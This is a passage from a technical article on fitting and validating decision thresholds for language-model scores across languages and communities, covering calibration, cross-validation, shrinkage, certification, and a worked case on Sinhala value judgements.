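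The same cut-off can accept different shares of a model's answers in two languages with equal calibration error, because that measure only compares confidence with accuracy within each language. For example, a model might be 80% accurate in both languages. In the first, half its answers have a confidence of 0.95 and half have 0.65, and these confidences match the share of correct answers in each half. In the second, every answer has a confidence of 0.80. The calibration error is 0 in both, but a cut-off of 0.9 accepts half the answers in the first language and none in the second, because only in the first does the model's confidence distinguish the answers that are almost certainly right from the rest.

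The check sometimes detects such differences. It detected higher error than in English for one language on Microsoft's interface and for six on Perplexity's. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the OpenAI model's calibration error differed detectably from English in 10 of 14 languages, and up to 29% of the answers the gate accepted were wrong.

#### What separate thresholds left unrepaired

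A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict for some languages. The researchers therefore fitted a threshold for each language on half of the requests, aiming for a selective error of 5%, and applied it to the other half. Across 200 random splits, English still averaged 17.3 to 18.9 points more coverage than the mean of the other languages. This comparison includes requests the model got wrong, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 8.6 to 11.7 points at the fixed threshold. The fitted thresholds are imprecise, and about half of them produced an error above the 5% target on new requests.

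This result helps to identify the cause, because a separate threshold for each language removes the effect of confidence that is too low or squeezed into a narrow range. Neither problem changes how the answers rank by confidence. The remaining difference must come from lower accuracy or from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Yao and colleagues also cite a test of another interface, Jev, on regional languages of Indonesia. Its calibration error was no larger in those languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

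#### Translation

Translating every request into English before classification reduced the gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. On the OpenAI model, coverage rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese. When thresholds were fitted to the 5% error target, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points. Translation clearly raised the other languages' coverage at that target on two interfaces, but the improvement on the OpenAI model could be due to chance. On those two interfaces, translation therefore did more than raise or lower the scores, because changing the threshold alone could not have increased coverage at the same error rate.

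The requests were originally written in English, so translating them back into English might just have recovered the originals. It did so word for word in 18% of cases, but the gap shrank by a similar amount when those cases were excluded. The researchers also tested 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages. On requests answered correctly in both versions, the gate handled the human English translation 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than the original.

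Translating the question and options into the user's language did not narrow the gap. On the OpenAI model, the gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points in a smaller sample, and on the other two interfaces it barely changed. A prompt entirely in the local language is therefore not necessarily fairer than a mixed one.

### From intents to values

A confidence gate sends uncertain cases to a person, which causes a delay or some human work, whereas a yes/no threshold turns every score into an answer. If a model correctly favours yes with a score of 0.95 in one language and 0.60 in another, a threshold of 0.5 makes both a yes, but a threshold of 0.8 makes the second a wrong no. Lower confidence alone causes no errors at 0.5, but it matters more as the threshold moves away from 0.5, which happens when one error is worse than the other. In the intent study, too, the difference in coverage on the OpenAI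 model grew with the threshold, from an average of 6 points at 0.7 to 15 points at 0.95.

The finding most likely to carry over to yes/no questions is that a model can express different confidence in the same content depending on the language, and that accuracy and average calibration error may not reveal this. The size of the gap will probably differ, since yes/no questions have two options instead of 59. It is therefore worth counting how many statements pass the threshold in each language, and how many of the real yeses are among them.

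Translating a prompt is much riskier for value questions than for commands such as a request to play music. The request means the same in every language, so translation affects only how well the model interprets it. The right answer to a question about divorce depends on whose answer the model should predict, and the language of the prompt may be one clue to that. Eriksson and colleagues found that when a prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their ratings for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. An English translation that drops the name of the community could therefore move the scores towards the model's predictions for Americans.

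The evidence on opinions and norms mildly favours prompting in the local language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to state the distribution of answers to World Values Survey questions. Switching from English to the language of the questionnaire brought the models' answers closer to the country's real ones in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The gains were small. When the prompt told the models to answer as someone from China, their average match with Chinese respondents rose from 0.836 in English to 0.859 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect match. In the norms study, prompts in the local language also reduced errors slightly, by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the five-point range.

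Neither study tested yes/no thresholds, and a better average match doesn't guarantee better ranking of the statements. Someone choosing between the two languages should name the group in both prompts, score the same held-out statements with each, and compare the AUROCs before fitting a threshold. If the English prompt ranks the statements better, its scores are the better starting point even if they are further from the right level, because a threshold can correct the level.

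## Fitting thresholds on held-out human responses

Once the prompt and model are fixed, choosing a threshold is a short calculation that compares the model's scores with human answers and finds the cut-off that best meets the objective. Estimating how well that threshold will work on new questions and people is harder, because a threshold nearly always performs better on the answers used to choose it.

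### Splitting by question and by respondent

Survey answers form a grid, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. Splitting the individual answers at random puts the same questions and the same people in both the fitting data and the test data, and either overlap can hide an error.

Suppose 60% of a group accept a statement about divorce, and the model scores it 0.58 for everyone. If half of these answers are in the fitting data and half in the test data, a threshold just below 0.58 gets about 60% right in both halves. But the same threshold may do worse on another statement that scores 0.58, because perhaps only 40% of people accept that one. Splitting the answers to a single statement doesn't test for this.

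Suppose the 40 people who answered are more permissive than their community. Their answers contain too many yeses, so the fitted threshold is too low. The threshold will still look right when tested on other answers from the same 40 people, because those answers also contain too many yeses. Detecting the error requires answers from new respondents.

It is therefore best to set aside some questions and some respondents, and to test only on answers where both are new. With 200 respondents, 100 questions and 30% of each set aside, the 20,000 answers divide like this:

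| | 70 fitting questions | 30 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 fitting respondents | 9,800 answers for fitting | 4,200 unused |
| 60 test respondents | 4,200 unused | 1,800 answers for testing |

This leaves 42% of the answers unused. They can still help explain a bad test result, for example by showing whether the threshold also fails for test respondents on the fitting questions. If the target is the majority answer, the fitting respondents supply the labels for the fitting questions, and the test respondents supply the labels for the test questions.

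Rewordings and translations of a statement belong on the same side of the split, and so do the two statements of one Sri Lankan item. Someone who will only use a fixed list of questions, such as the same survey every year, doesn't need to split by question but still needs new respondents.

### The procedure

```
TEST = some respondents and some questions, untouched until the end
FIT  = the other respondents' answers to the other questions

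divide the questions in FIT into 5 folds
for each fold:
    train the model on the other 4 folds      # skip if nothing is trained
    score the statements in this fold

for t = 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99:
    value[t] = objective(decisions "score >= t", human answers)
t_final = middle of the longest unbroken run of best thresholds

retrain the model on all of FIT               # skip if nothing is trained
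write down t_final, the objective, the prompt and the model version
score TEST, apply t_final, report the result once
```

The loop over folds produces out-of-fold scores, each from a model that has not trained on the statement it scores. Models usually give more extreme scores to statements they trained on. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the accepted statements in its training data about 0.95 and the rejected ones about 0.05, but gives new statements about 0.70 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 then separates the training statements perfectly but predicts yes for every rejected statement in the new data.

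The same applies to a recalibration map or to solved examples chosen for the prompt. If training also uses respondents' answers, each respondent's answers must stay within one fold. A ready-made model with a fixed prompt needs no training, so one can use its scores directly. Its training data may still include published survey results, and only recent or unpublished questions protect against that.

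With small samples, several thresholds often fit equally well. In the earlier example of four family statements, every threshold above 0.68 and up to 0.81 classified all four correctly. The middle of that range, about 0.75, is a better choice than either end because it leaves room for error on both sides.

An evenly spaced grid can also be too coarse. If all scores lie between 0.45 and 0.60, steps of 0.01 provide only about 15 useful thresholds. In *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), Ispas and Nisioi avoided this problem in a system that detects AI-written code by using 99 quantiles of the scores as candidate thresholds. The candidates were therefore closest together where the scores were most concentrated.

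The test data can serve as a test only once. If someone changes the threshold after a disappointing result and tests again, the test answers have been used to fit the threshold.

### Why the best threshold looks better than it is

If a model's scores are pure noise and statements are equally likely to get a yes or a no, any threshold gets 50% of new statements right on average. But if one tries every possible threshold on 40 such statements and keeps the best, it gets 61% of those 40 right on average. With 400 statements, it gets 54% right. The extra points come from choosing the threshold that happens to fit the sample. The effect is smaller for a useful model with few scores near the cut-off, but it doesn't disappear.

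*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) reports that published F1 scores on one popular credit-card fraud dataset range from about 0.70 to above 0.98. Recent critiques attribute a substantial part of that range to flawed evaluation, including choosing the threshold on the same data used to compute the reported score. The Python library scikit-learn has a tool for choosing thresholds by cross-validation, and its documentation warns against choosing the threshold on data also used to fit the model.

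A separate test set solves the problem if there are enough answers. Otherwise, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. It divides the data into five outer folds, sets one aside, and runs the whole procedure on the other four, including the inner folds that produce out-of-fold scores. It then applies the resulting threshold to the outer fold that was set aside. After five rounds, every answer has been used for testing once, with a threshold chosen without it.

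The average of the five results estimates how well the procedure works on new data, not how well any single threshold works, since each round produces its own. The threshold for actual use comes from running the procedure once more on all the data. The spread of the five thresholds shows how well the data determine it. Values of 0.61, 0.63, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62 suggest the data determine it well, but if the values run from 0.35 to 0.80, the data hardly determine it and the default might do just as well.

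Every choice that depends on the results has to be made inside the outer loop. A team that tries ten prompts on all the data and keeps the best has already used the test answers, even if it fits the threshold correctly afterwards.

The margin of error should also account for the search for a threshold. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) compared typed decision interfaces with other models on business, intent and social-science tasks. Several of their questions referred to the same text, so they resampled whole texts and refitted the threshold each time. For a survey, one would resample respondents and questions.

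### Four ways to choose the threshold

Plain grid search maximises one measure. This example reuses the 100 invented cases from the discussion of objectives, 27 of which are real yeses. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Threshold | Yeses | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 80% | 30% | 79% | 0.432 | 0.34 |
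| 0.6 | 20 | 70% | 52% | 81% | 0.596 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 60% | 67% | 79% | 0.632 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 53% | 78% | 75% | 0.627 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 27% | 100% | 27% | 0.425 | 0 |

Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.6, and F1 is highest at 0.4. But F1 is only 0.005 lower at 0.3, so a few different answers would put 0.3 ahead of 0.4.

#### Search under a constraint

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained models to recognise which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or achievement, a sentence expresses. This is one of the few studies of thresholds that deal with values, although recognising a value in a sentence is different from predicting whether people accept a statement.

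Most of these values appear in fewer than 5% of sentences, so a threshold of 0.5 can miss many of them. For each value, the researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 14,904 validation sentences and chose the one with the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 0.40. They kept these thresholds fixed and reported results on 14,569 test sentences.

In the table above, this rule selects 0.3, which has the highest recall of the thresholds that meet the requirement. A moderation team could use the same approach to find as many unacceptable posts as possible while making sure at least 80% of the posts it removes are unacceptable.

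The precision requirement applies only to the fitting data, so precision on new data can fall below it. In case no threshold meets the requirement, the procedure needs a fallback chosen in advance, such as the pooled threshold or a person's decision.

#### GHOST

When yes answers are rare, one or two cases can determine which threshold a grid search selects. GHOST, which Esposito, Landrum and colleagues published in 2021 for drug discovery, reduces this dependence. It draws many random subsets of the training data, each with the same share of yes cases, and calculates kappa for every threshold in every subset. It then selects the threshold with the highest median kappa, which makes it less likely to choose one that does well only because of a few unusual cases.

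Musayev reports that Esposito and colleagues tested GHOST on 138 public datasets and found that most classifiers benefited. The results can still depend heavily on the split, so *Graph-Based Bidirectional Transformer Decision Threshold Adjustment Algorithm for Class-Imbalanced Molecular Data* (2024) ran GHOST with four kinds of classifier over 50 random splits. For value questions, GHOST would be most useful for statements that hardly anyone accepts or posts that are rarely unacceptable.

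#### Recalibration followed by 0.5

The fourth method recalibrates the scores and keeps the threshold at 0.5. For a single group, this gives the same decisions as some threshold on the original scores. Suppose the recalibration map g is strictly increasing and equals 0.5 at some score t. Then g(s) ≥ 0.5 exactly when s ≥ t.

With the equation that medical statisticians use, the recalibrated log-odds are a + b × ln(s/(1 − s)). They are 0 at the threshold, so

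ln(t/(1 − t)) = −a/b.

If the fitted values are a = −0.9 and b = 0.75, then −a/b = 1.2 and t = 0.77. Recalibrating every score and applying a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions as applying a threshold of 0.77 to the original scores.

Unlike a direct search, recalibration produces a map that works for other objectives too. If a false yes is three times as bad as a false no, the threshold on recalibrated scores is 0.75, which corresponds to 0.93 on the original ones. The threshold also tends to vary less from sample to sample than one from a grid search, because every answer helps to determine a and b, while a grid search depends mainly on the answers near the cut-off. However, if the true relationship between scores and answers has a different shape from the map, the threshold can be systematically wrong.

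More flexible maps lack this stability. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing curve to the answers, and the point where its curve crosses 0.5 is also the threshold with the highest accuracy on the fitting data. Using it with a threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a grid search for accuracy, and chance inflates its accuracy on the fitting data by the same amount.

The two-parameter equation is usually the better choice with a few hundred answers or fewer. A grid search suits larger samples and measures such as F1, and a constrained search suits cases where the threshold must meet a fixed requirement.

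### How much tuning helps

In Yeste and Rosso's study, tuning the thresholds gave mixed results for broad categories of values. The table shows the average F1 on the test data for each pair of categories, using the same model:

| Categories | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Self-Protection | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social Focus and Personal Focus | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement | 0.48 | 0.50 |
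| Openness to Change and Conservation | 0.42 | 0.38 |

According to the paper's abstract, threshold tuning improved performance on Social Focus and Personal Focus from 0.41 to 0.57. But the model that reached 0.57 also had extra input features, such as word lists for emotions. For the original model, tuning added only 0.02. The researchers trained each model once and advise caution about differences of 0.01 to 0.02. The evidence was stronger for the individual values, where tuned thresholds did significantly better than a threshold of 0.5 in every comparison they tested.

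Yeste and Rosso attribute the decline for Openness to Change and Conservation to overfitting, since only about 8% of sentences express Openness. Another possible reason is that the search did not maximise F1. For example, a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.50 satisfy the constraint and give an F1 of 0.44, while a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.42 give 0.48. A constrained search would choose the first pair because its recall is higher.

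Musayev provides broader evidence, although none of it concerns values and 30 of the 45 tasks were artificial. Musayev trained four kinds of classifier on each task, then chose the threshold with the best F1 on a separate part of the training data. On the test data, F1 was on average 0.059 higher than with a threshold of 0.5. It rose in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and classifier and fell in 31.

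The gain depended on how rare yes was. It averaged 0.120 with one yes for every 15 to 40 noes, but became a small loss of 0.009 with fewer than five noes for each yes. Many sets of value statements fall in this last range, including the Sri Lankan ones. But Musayev's classifiers were trained on the task's own labels. A language model that is biased towards "no" by the answer format can need a different threshold even when yes and no are equally common.

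Musayev also found that calibration error on the validation data did not predict how much F1 would improve (correlation −0.09). This makes sense because the best threshold for F1 is usually below 0.5, even for perfectly calibrated scores. Good calibration therefore doesn't justify skipping the threshold search unless the objective is accuracy.

The effect of tuning a threshold on one dataset is a poor guide to its effect on another. Tuning lowered a random forest's F1 by 0.002 on the fraud data, but over the 45 tasks random forests gained 0.101 on average, more than any other type of classifier. Likewise, an improvement in one country is weak evidence that the next country needs a new threshold.

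### Small groups

Many communities will have only a few dozen answers. If 85% of 40 decisions are right, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(0.85 × 0.15/40) = 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The true accuracy could easily be between 74% and 96%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 320 answers. Even the 203 labelled questions available for the Sri Lankan search give a standard error of about 2.2 points at an accuracy of 89%.

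These figures assume independent answers. If eight people answered five questions each, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large. The standard error then rises from 5.6 to 6.7 points.

Comparing two thresholds on the same 40 answers provides limited evidence, because only the decisions that change can favor one over the other. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes six decisions, four for the better and two for the worse, so accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. If each change were as likely to help as to hurt, at least four of the six would be improvements 34% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for 0.6.

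Thresholds fitted on small samples can miss their error target on new data. In their work on typed decision interfaces, Yao and colleagues fitted a confidence threshold for voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages, using 83 requests per language and aiming to keep errors among accepted answers to 5%. On 67 new requests per language, the error exceeded 5% in 17 languages. The worst was Norwegian Bokmål, where the fitted threshold was 0.42 and 9 of 58 accepted answers were wrong. Bokmål was the only language where the excess was too large to be explained by chance in the new requests. When they fitted thresholds on only 25 requests per language, the error exceeded 10% in five languages.

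### Shrinking towards the pooled threshold

A small group's own threshold is unreliable, but a threshold fitted to all groups together may be wrong for that group. Yeste and Rosso suggest pulling the thresholds of rare categories towards a common value. The same approach, called shrinkage, works for small groups:

threshold = w × group's own threshold + (1 − w) × pooled threshold.

The weight w depends on how precisely the data determine the group's threshold and on how much groups really differ:

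w = V/(V + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the group's threshold. One can estimate it by resampling the group's answers many times, refitting the threshold each time, and taking the standard deviation of the refitted thresholds. V is the variance of the groups' true best thresholds, which can be estimated by subtracting the average SE² from the variance of the fitted thresholds.

In an invented example, the pooled threshold is 0.55. A community with 40 answers has a fitted threshold of 0.79, with a standard error of 0.12. The fitted thresholds of similarly small communities have a standard deviation of 0.14, so their variance is 0.0196. Sampling error accounts for 0.12² = 0.0144 of this, leaving V = 0.0052. The weight is 0.0052/(0.0052 + 0.0144) = 0.27, and the community's threshold becomes

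0.27 × 0.79 + 0.73 × 0.55 = 0.61.

A larger community with the same fitted threshold but a standard error of 0.04 would have a weight of 0.76 and a shrunken threshold of 0.73. If V is zero or below, the data show no real differences between groups, and all groups can use the pooled threshold. Shrinking the intercept of the recalibration equation in the same way is often more stable.

If 90% of the answers come from one large country, the pooled threshold is in effect that country's threshold. An average that counts each group equally avoids this. A threshold fitted to one group can fit another poorly. In Yao and colleagues' data, over 200 random splits of 150 requests per language, thresholds fitted to each language missed the 5% target 47% of the time, and the English threshold missed it 69% of the time.

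Ispas and Nisioi used a simpler blend in their code-detection system. Their training data contained three programming languages, but the test data also included others, such as JavaScript and Go. They trained on two languages at a time, scored the third, and found the threshold with the best F1 on these out-of-fold scores. They then found a second threshold on 1,000 examples that a simple classifier had got wrong, and used the average of the two as the final threshold.

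They also fitted a threshold for each programming language on the difficult examples, and used the blended threshold when the system didn't recognise the language. The system came sixth of 81 teams, but the researchers did not test it without these thresholds, so it is unclear whether they helped. The equal weights also don't account for how much data each threshold was fitted on. A set of only difficult examples also has a different mix of cases from the data the system will be used on. A threshold that is best for contested value statements may likewise be wrong for a normal mix.

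Leaving out a whole language is more clearly useful. Fitting a threshold on all countries but one, testing it on the country left out, and repeating this for every country shows how well the threshold is likely to work in a country with no human answers.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Shrinkage improves thresholds on average but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular group. Learn-then-Test provides a guarantee by accepting a threshold only if a statistical test rules out an error rate above a chosen limit. With a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, at most 10% of samples will lead it to choose a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%.

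For value questions, one could require that at most 5% of the statements a system accepts without human review are ones that most of the group rejects. Only labelled statements that score at or above the threshold count towards this error rate. This works for predicting the majority's answer, but rarely for predicting individual answers. If 30% of people disagree with the majority and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, no threshold will bring the error rate down to 5%.

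#### Why 45 cases or 122

Suppose the true error rate is exactly 5%. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is 0.95ⁿ. To reject this error rate with 90% confidence, that chance must be at most 10%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.10, so n ≥ ln(0.10)/ln(0.95) = 44.9.

Certifying one threshold therefore takes 45 cases with no errors, 77 with one error, or 105 with two.

Trying 50 thresholds creates the same selection problem as before, because each bad threshold has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% among the 50 tests, leaving 0.2% for each:

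0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.002, so n ≥ ln(0.002)/ln(0.95) = 121.2.

Now even a threshold with no errors needs 122 labelled cases at or above it. If a community has 40 labelled statements and only 15 reach the threshold, getting all 15 right rules out only error rates above about 14%, even with a single test.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. It tests the thresholds in a predetermined order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. So 45 cases without an error are again enough for each test.

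But the strictest threshold may have too few cases to pass its test. Yao and colleagues had 83 labelled requests per language and started at 0.99. No language had more than 26 requests at or above that threshold, so every test failed at the first step. The Bonferroni version could not have passed either, since it needed 122 requests.

In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) describe a system that lets a model answer directly when it is confident and reason at length otherwise. They use a better starting point, the strictest threshold that has enough cases to pass if none are errors. This choice depends only on the number of cases, not on whether the answers are right, so the guarantee still holds.

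They also count all decisions made from one template as a single case, because near-copies provide little new evidence. In a value survey, rewordings of one statement should likewise count as one case.

#### Certification by number of labels

Yao and colleagues then repeated the test with more labelled requests and 200 random splits for each of the 51 languages. The table shows how often fixed-sequence testing certified a threshold, and how often an ordinary fitted threshold exceeded the 5% target on new requests:

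| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna: certified | gpt-6-luna: ordinary threshold missed | Microsoft-Decision-1: certified | Microsoft-Decision-1: ordinary threshold missed | Perplexity Decider: certified | Perplexity Decider: ordinary threshold missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 61.6% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 4% | 54.4% |
| 150 | 2% | 59.1% | 30% | 56.3% | 27% | 53.1% |
| 300 | 11% | 51.4% | 63% | 52.5% | 55% | 50.2% |
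| 500 | 18% | 48.9% | 87% | 52.7% | 78% | 51.2% |

Ordinary thresholds still missed the target about half the time with 500 labels. The search picks the lowest threshold with an error of at most 5% on the fitting data, so the true error is usually close to 5% and may be above or below it. More labels make the misses smaller but not much rarer. Someone who can't certify a threshold could at least aim for 3% error on the fitting data when the real limit is 5%.

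The details of the test also affect whether a threshold is certified. With 500 labels, the Bonferroni version certified a threshold in only 0.6%, 23% and 19% of cases on the three interfaces. When the fixed sequence started at 1.00 instead of 0.99, no threshold passed on the Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces, because their probabilities never reach 1.00.

Like the fixed confidence threshold, certification favoured English. With 500 labels on Perplexity's interface, it succeeded in every split for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer. Applying the same "certify or send to a person" rule to every language would therefore leave people with much more work in some languages than in others.

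#### What the guarantee costs

A certified threshold is usually stricter than necessary. Rafe and Das tested Jev on requests with 150 possible intents. An ordinary held-out threshold accepted 93% of its answers, with an error rate of 4.9%. A threshold certified with the Bonferroni correction accepted only 53%, with an error rate of 0.9%. On the business tasks, most models had no threshold that passed certification.

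The guarantee also covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones, and even then it can fail. Ding and colleagues used 95% confidence and a target error of 10%. One of their four models had an error of 10.5% on the test data, although the difference could be due to chance in that sample.

For a community with 40 answers, a guarantee of 5% usually can't be achieved. A shrunken threshold is more realistic there, with human review for statements that score close to it. Certification becomes practical with several hundred labels and is most worthwhile when a wrong yes leads directly to an action, such as publishing or removing a post.

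## A worked case: thresholds for Sinhala value judgements

Kotalawala and Jayatilleke fitted three thresholds to their system's Sri Lankan answers and raised its accuracy on them from 0.890 to 0.916. This is one of the few published cases in which fitted thresholds determine which statements a system predicts a society will accept. It also shows how a threshold can reflect something other than values, since much of the gain probably comes from the order in which the dataset lists its statements.

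### The task and the system

The competition combines three datasets. PlurVA-LLM 2026 lists 4,000 dilemmas from daily life in China, 1,834 Indonesian dilemmas based on news stories, and 1,000 Sri Lankan items in Sinhala. Teams received about 20% of each dataset with answers, and the organisers kept the rest for the official evaluation. For Sri Lanka, this meant 203 labelled questions for development and 797 for evaluation. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke entered the track that limits models to 8 billion parameters and bans commercial services. The other track allows any model.

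They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data from all three countries at once. The training set had 11,056 examples, most of them reordered copies of the same questions, and only 576 were Sri Lankan. For the Chinese and Indonesian questions, which each have four options, the system picks the most probable option and needs no threshold. The case therefore can't show whether the three countries need different cut-offs.

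For a Sri Lankan question, the system shows the model one statement at a time and asks whether it is a correct and socially appropriate answer. The prompt includes the value being tested, such as tolerance, but not whether the statement is A or B.

Several changes improved the Sri Lankan results before the thresholds did:

| Version of the system | Accuracy on Sri Lankan questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Sri Lankan data only, choosing among the four replies | 0.832 |
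| The same, with a yes/no question for each statement | 0.834 |
| Trained on all three countries together | 0.873 |
| With 85 more questions adapted from school exams | 0.890 |
| With three fitted thresholds | 0.916 |

Splitting the questions into yes/no decisions hardly helped by itself, but it produced the two scores needed for the thresholds. The thresholds then improved the results more than the extra questions had, without further training. They raised the three-country average, which determines the ranking, from 0.796 to 0.805.

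### The rule

With a threshold of 0.5 for both statements, the system accepted statement B too often. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke looked for better values by five-fold cross-validation on the labelled questions. They first chose the threshold that gave the most accurate decisions on statement B. They then chose two thresholds for statement A, one for questions where the system rejects B and one for questions where it accepts B. The resulting rule is:

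- If B scores at least 0.92, accept B, and accept A as well if it scores at least 0.50.
- If B scores less than 0.92, reject B, and accept A if it scores at least 0.16.

The tolerance question from the beginning, where the right reply is B (respecting other people's opinions) and not A (breaking off relations), shows how this works. The scores are invented:

| Score of A | Score of B | Reply at 0.5 | Decision on B | Threshold for A | Reply under the fitted rule |
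|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.97 | B | accept | 0.50 | B |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | B | reject | 0.16 | neither |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | B | reject | 0.16 | A |

In the last row, the model scores the tolerant statement clearly higher, but the rule returns the intolerant one. The rule can still raise overall accuracy, because A is the right reply far more often than B in this dataset and few questions have scores like these.

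The rule strongly favours A. If we plot each pair of scores as a point in a square, the region that leads to the reply "A" covers 0.92 × 0.84 = 77% of the square, compared with 25% when both thresholds are 0.5. The actual share of A replies is smaller because real scores aren't spread evenly over the square.

### Reconstructing the thresholds from base rates

Kotalawala and Jayatilleke fitted the thresholds by search instead of deriving them from base rates. But their counts are enough to calculate what the thresholds should be if base rates were the only reason to move them, though this calculation isn't in the paper.

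| Decision | Labelled questions | Statement acceptable | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement B | 203 | 76 | 37% |
| Statement A, when B is not acceptable | 127 | 107 | 84% |
| Statement A, when B is acceptable | 76 | 43 | 57% |

The Sri Lankan training examples, including the 85 extra questions, had 311 yes answers and 265 no answers. If the model's scores reflect this mix, the base-rate adjustment for groups gives each threshold t as

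t/(1 − t) = (311/265) × (number of noes / number of yeses).

For statement B, this is 1.17 × 127/76 = 1.96, so the threshold t is 0.66. For statement A, it is 1.17 × 20/107 = 0.22 when B is not acceptable and 1.17 × 33/43 = 0.90 when B is acceptable, so the thresholds are 0.18 and 0.47. The fitted thresholds for A were close to these, at 0.16 and 0.50, but the fitted threshold for B was much higher than calculated, at 0.92.

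The match for A is weaker evidence than it looks. All six settings in the paper's main comparison keep the threshold for A at 0.50 when B is accepted, so 0.50 may be the default. Accuracy also stayed much the same over a wide range of thresholds, so the data don't determine 0.16 precisely.

The same flatness makes the mismatch for B less important. In one version of the paper, thresholds of 0.70 for B and 0.40 for A (when B is rejected) gave an accuracy of 0.910. Raising the B threshold to 0.92 and lowering the A threshold to 0.16 increased accuracy only to 0.9134. The paper says that relatively few cases fell below 0.92. This can't be literally true of statement B, because the system would then accept nearly every B, and 63% of them are wrong. It presumably means that few scores lie between 0.5 and 0.92. If so, thresholds of 0.66 and 0.92 would give the same decision on most questions.

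Overconfidence might also make a threshold more extreme, but the same degree of overconfidence cannot explain the thresholds for both statements. To move a threshold from 0.66 to 0.92, the model's log-odds would have to be about 3.6 times too large. Log-odds inflated by that factor would also move the threshold for A from 0.18 to below 0.01, whereas the fitted value is 0.16.

A more promising explanation is that the wrong B statements are harder to recognise than the wrong A statements. Muthugala and colleagues, who built the dataset, made many of the pairs by matching an exam question's correct answer with a distractor, a wrong option meant to sound plausible. If more distractors ended up as B, the wrong B statements would get unusually high scores. The base-rate formula assumes that wrong statements score alike in both positions, so its threshold for B would be too low. Comparing the average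 scores of wrong A and wrong B statements would test this explanation.

### Statement order or Sri Lankan values

The labels "A" and "B" have no meaning outside the dataset. The model isn't given them, so they can't affect its scores, but the thresholds depend on them. Suppose an A statement and a B statement from different questions both score 0.70, and the other statement in each question is clearly wrong. The system accepts the A statement and rejects the B statement. This difference can't come from what Sri Lankans think of the two statements.

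On the tolerance question, breaking off relations scored 0.15 and respecting opinions scored 0.72, and the rule wrongly gave "neither" as the reply. The respectful statement needed a score of 0.92 because it came second. If it had come first, it would have needed only 0.16, and the same scores would have given the right reply.

Position in the list is still a useful clue for the competition, because A is acceptable twice as often as B among the labelled questions. The evaluation questions seem to follow a similar pattern. Muthugala and colleagues tested one small model, Tiny-Aya-Fire, on all 1,000 Sinhala items with two prompts. Of its 2,000 replies, 1,021 were errors on items where the right reply was A, so A must be right for at least 511 items. Thresholds that favour A will therefore help on the evaluation questions too, whether or not they reflect anything about values.

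Kotalawala and Jayatilleke treated the same kind of imbalance differently in the Chinese data, where D was the right answer to 294 of 790 questions and B to only 123. They trained the model on four rotations of each question's options, so that every letter was right equally often, and averaged its probabilities over the four rotations when predicting. This kept the system from benefiting from the uneven positions of the right answers, whereas the Sinhala thresholds let it benefit from the imbalance.

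A bias in the base model doesn't explain the high threshold for B either. In Muthugala and colleagues' tests, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B often replied "B" to English versions of the questions, but their prompt showed both statements with their letters. A preference for the letter B or for the second statement can't affect a prompt that contains a single unlettered statement.

#### A test that needs no new model calls

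Since the model scores each statement separately, anyone with the scores could swap A and B in every question and recompute the replies. A threshold of 0.5 for both would accept the same statements as before, so accuracy would stay at exactly 0.890. Any fall in the fitted rule's accuracy would show how much that rule relies on the order of the statements.

Refitting the thresholds after the swap would be even more informative. If base rates are the main cause, the new values should move in a predictable direction. The table extends the base-rate calculation to a full swap and to a random order for each question:

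| Threshold | Fitted | Predicted, original order | Predicted, all swapped | Predicted, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement B | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Statement A, when B is rejected | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Statement A, when B is accepted | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

After a full swap, B's threshold should fall below 0.5. If the fitted threshold stayed near 0.92, the base-rate explanation would be wrong.

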